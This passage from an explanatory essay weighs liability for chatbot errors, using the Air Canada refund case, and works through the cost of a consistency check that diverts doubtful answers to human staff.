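The argument about shifted blame is strongest for lay users and for errors that only an expert would notice, while the reply to it is strongest for professionals working on matters they are trained to verify. Experts outside their field fall in between, as do lay users with an easy way to check, such as a parent who can read the dose on a medicine's label. A fair rule would account for whether the person could realistically have found the error, which depends on the question as well as the person.

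### Building caution into the product

A compromise would have developers and deployers (companies that offer a model to their own customers) test instructions and build the ones that work into the product. Unlike its customers, a deployer knows which questions people ask, has the right answers to many of them, and can repeat the test whenever the model changes. Air Canada could have found its error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to.

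Deployers can also make a chatbot abstain and pass doubtful questions to staff. In the *Nature* study of scoring rules, a consistency check withheld about 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the same rates held for a company whose chatbot gets 950 of 1,000 questions right:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 950 | about 814 |
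| Wrong answers shown | 50 | about 16 |
| Questions passed to staff | 0 | about 170 |

If staff spend $5 on each of those questions, the company pays $850 to prevent 34 wrong answers, or $25 per error prevented, plus the cost of the check's extra model responses. Real rates would differ because the company's questions are much easier than the obscure factual ones in the study.

An error can easily cost a customer more than $25, but preventing it saves the company that money only if the company would otherwise have had to pay for the error. Many customers would never discover the mistake, or would give up after a few emails. Moffatt spent months asking for a refund and then went to a tribunal. Decisions that make deployers liable therefore compensate the customer and also give companies a financial reason to pay for the check.

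Developers of general-purpose chatbots face a harder problem, since they can't prepare answers to every question or pass the doubtful ones to staff. Making the chatbots cautious by default would also lower their accuracy scores and might drive away users who prefer a confident reply.

A chatbot could withhold doubtful answers by default but give a labeled guess on request. People who had never heard of a confidence threshold would start with the safer setting, and someone settling a bet could get a guess by sending one more message.
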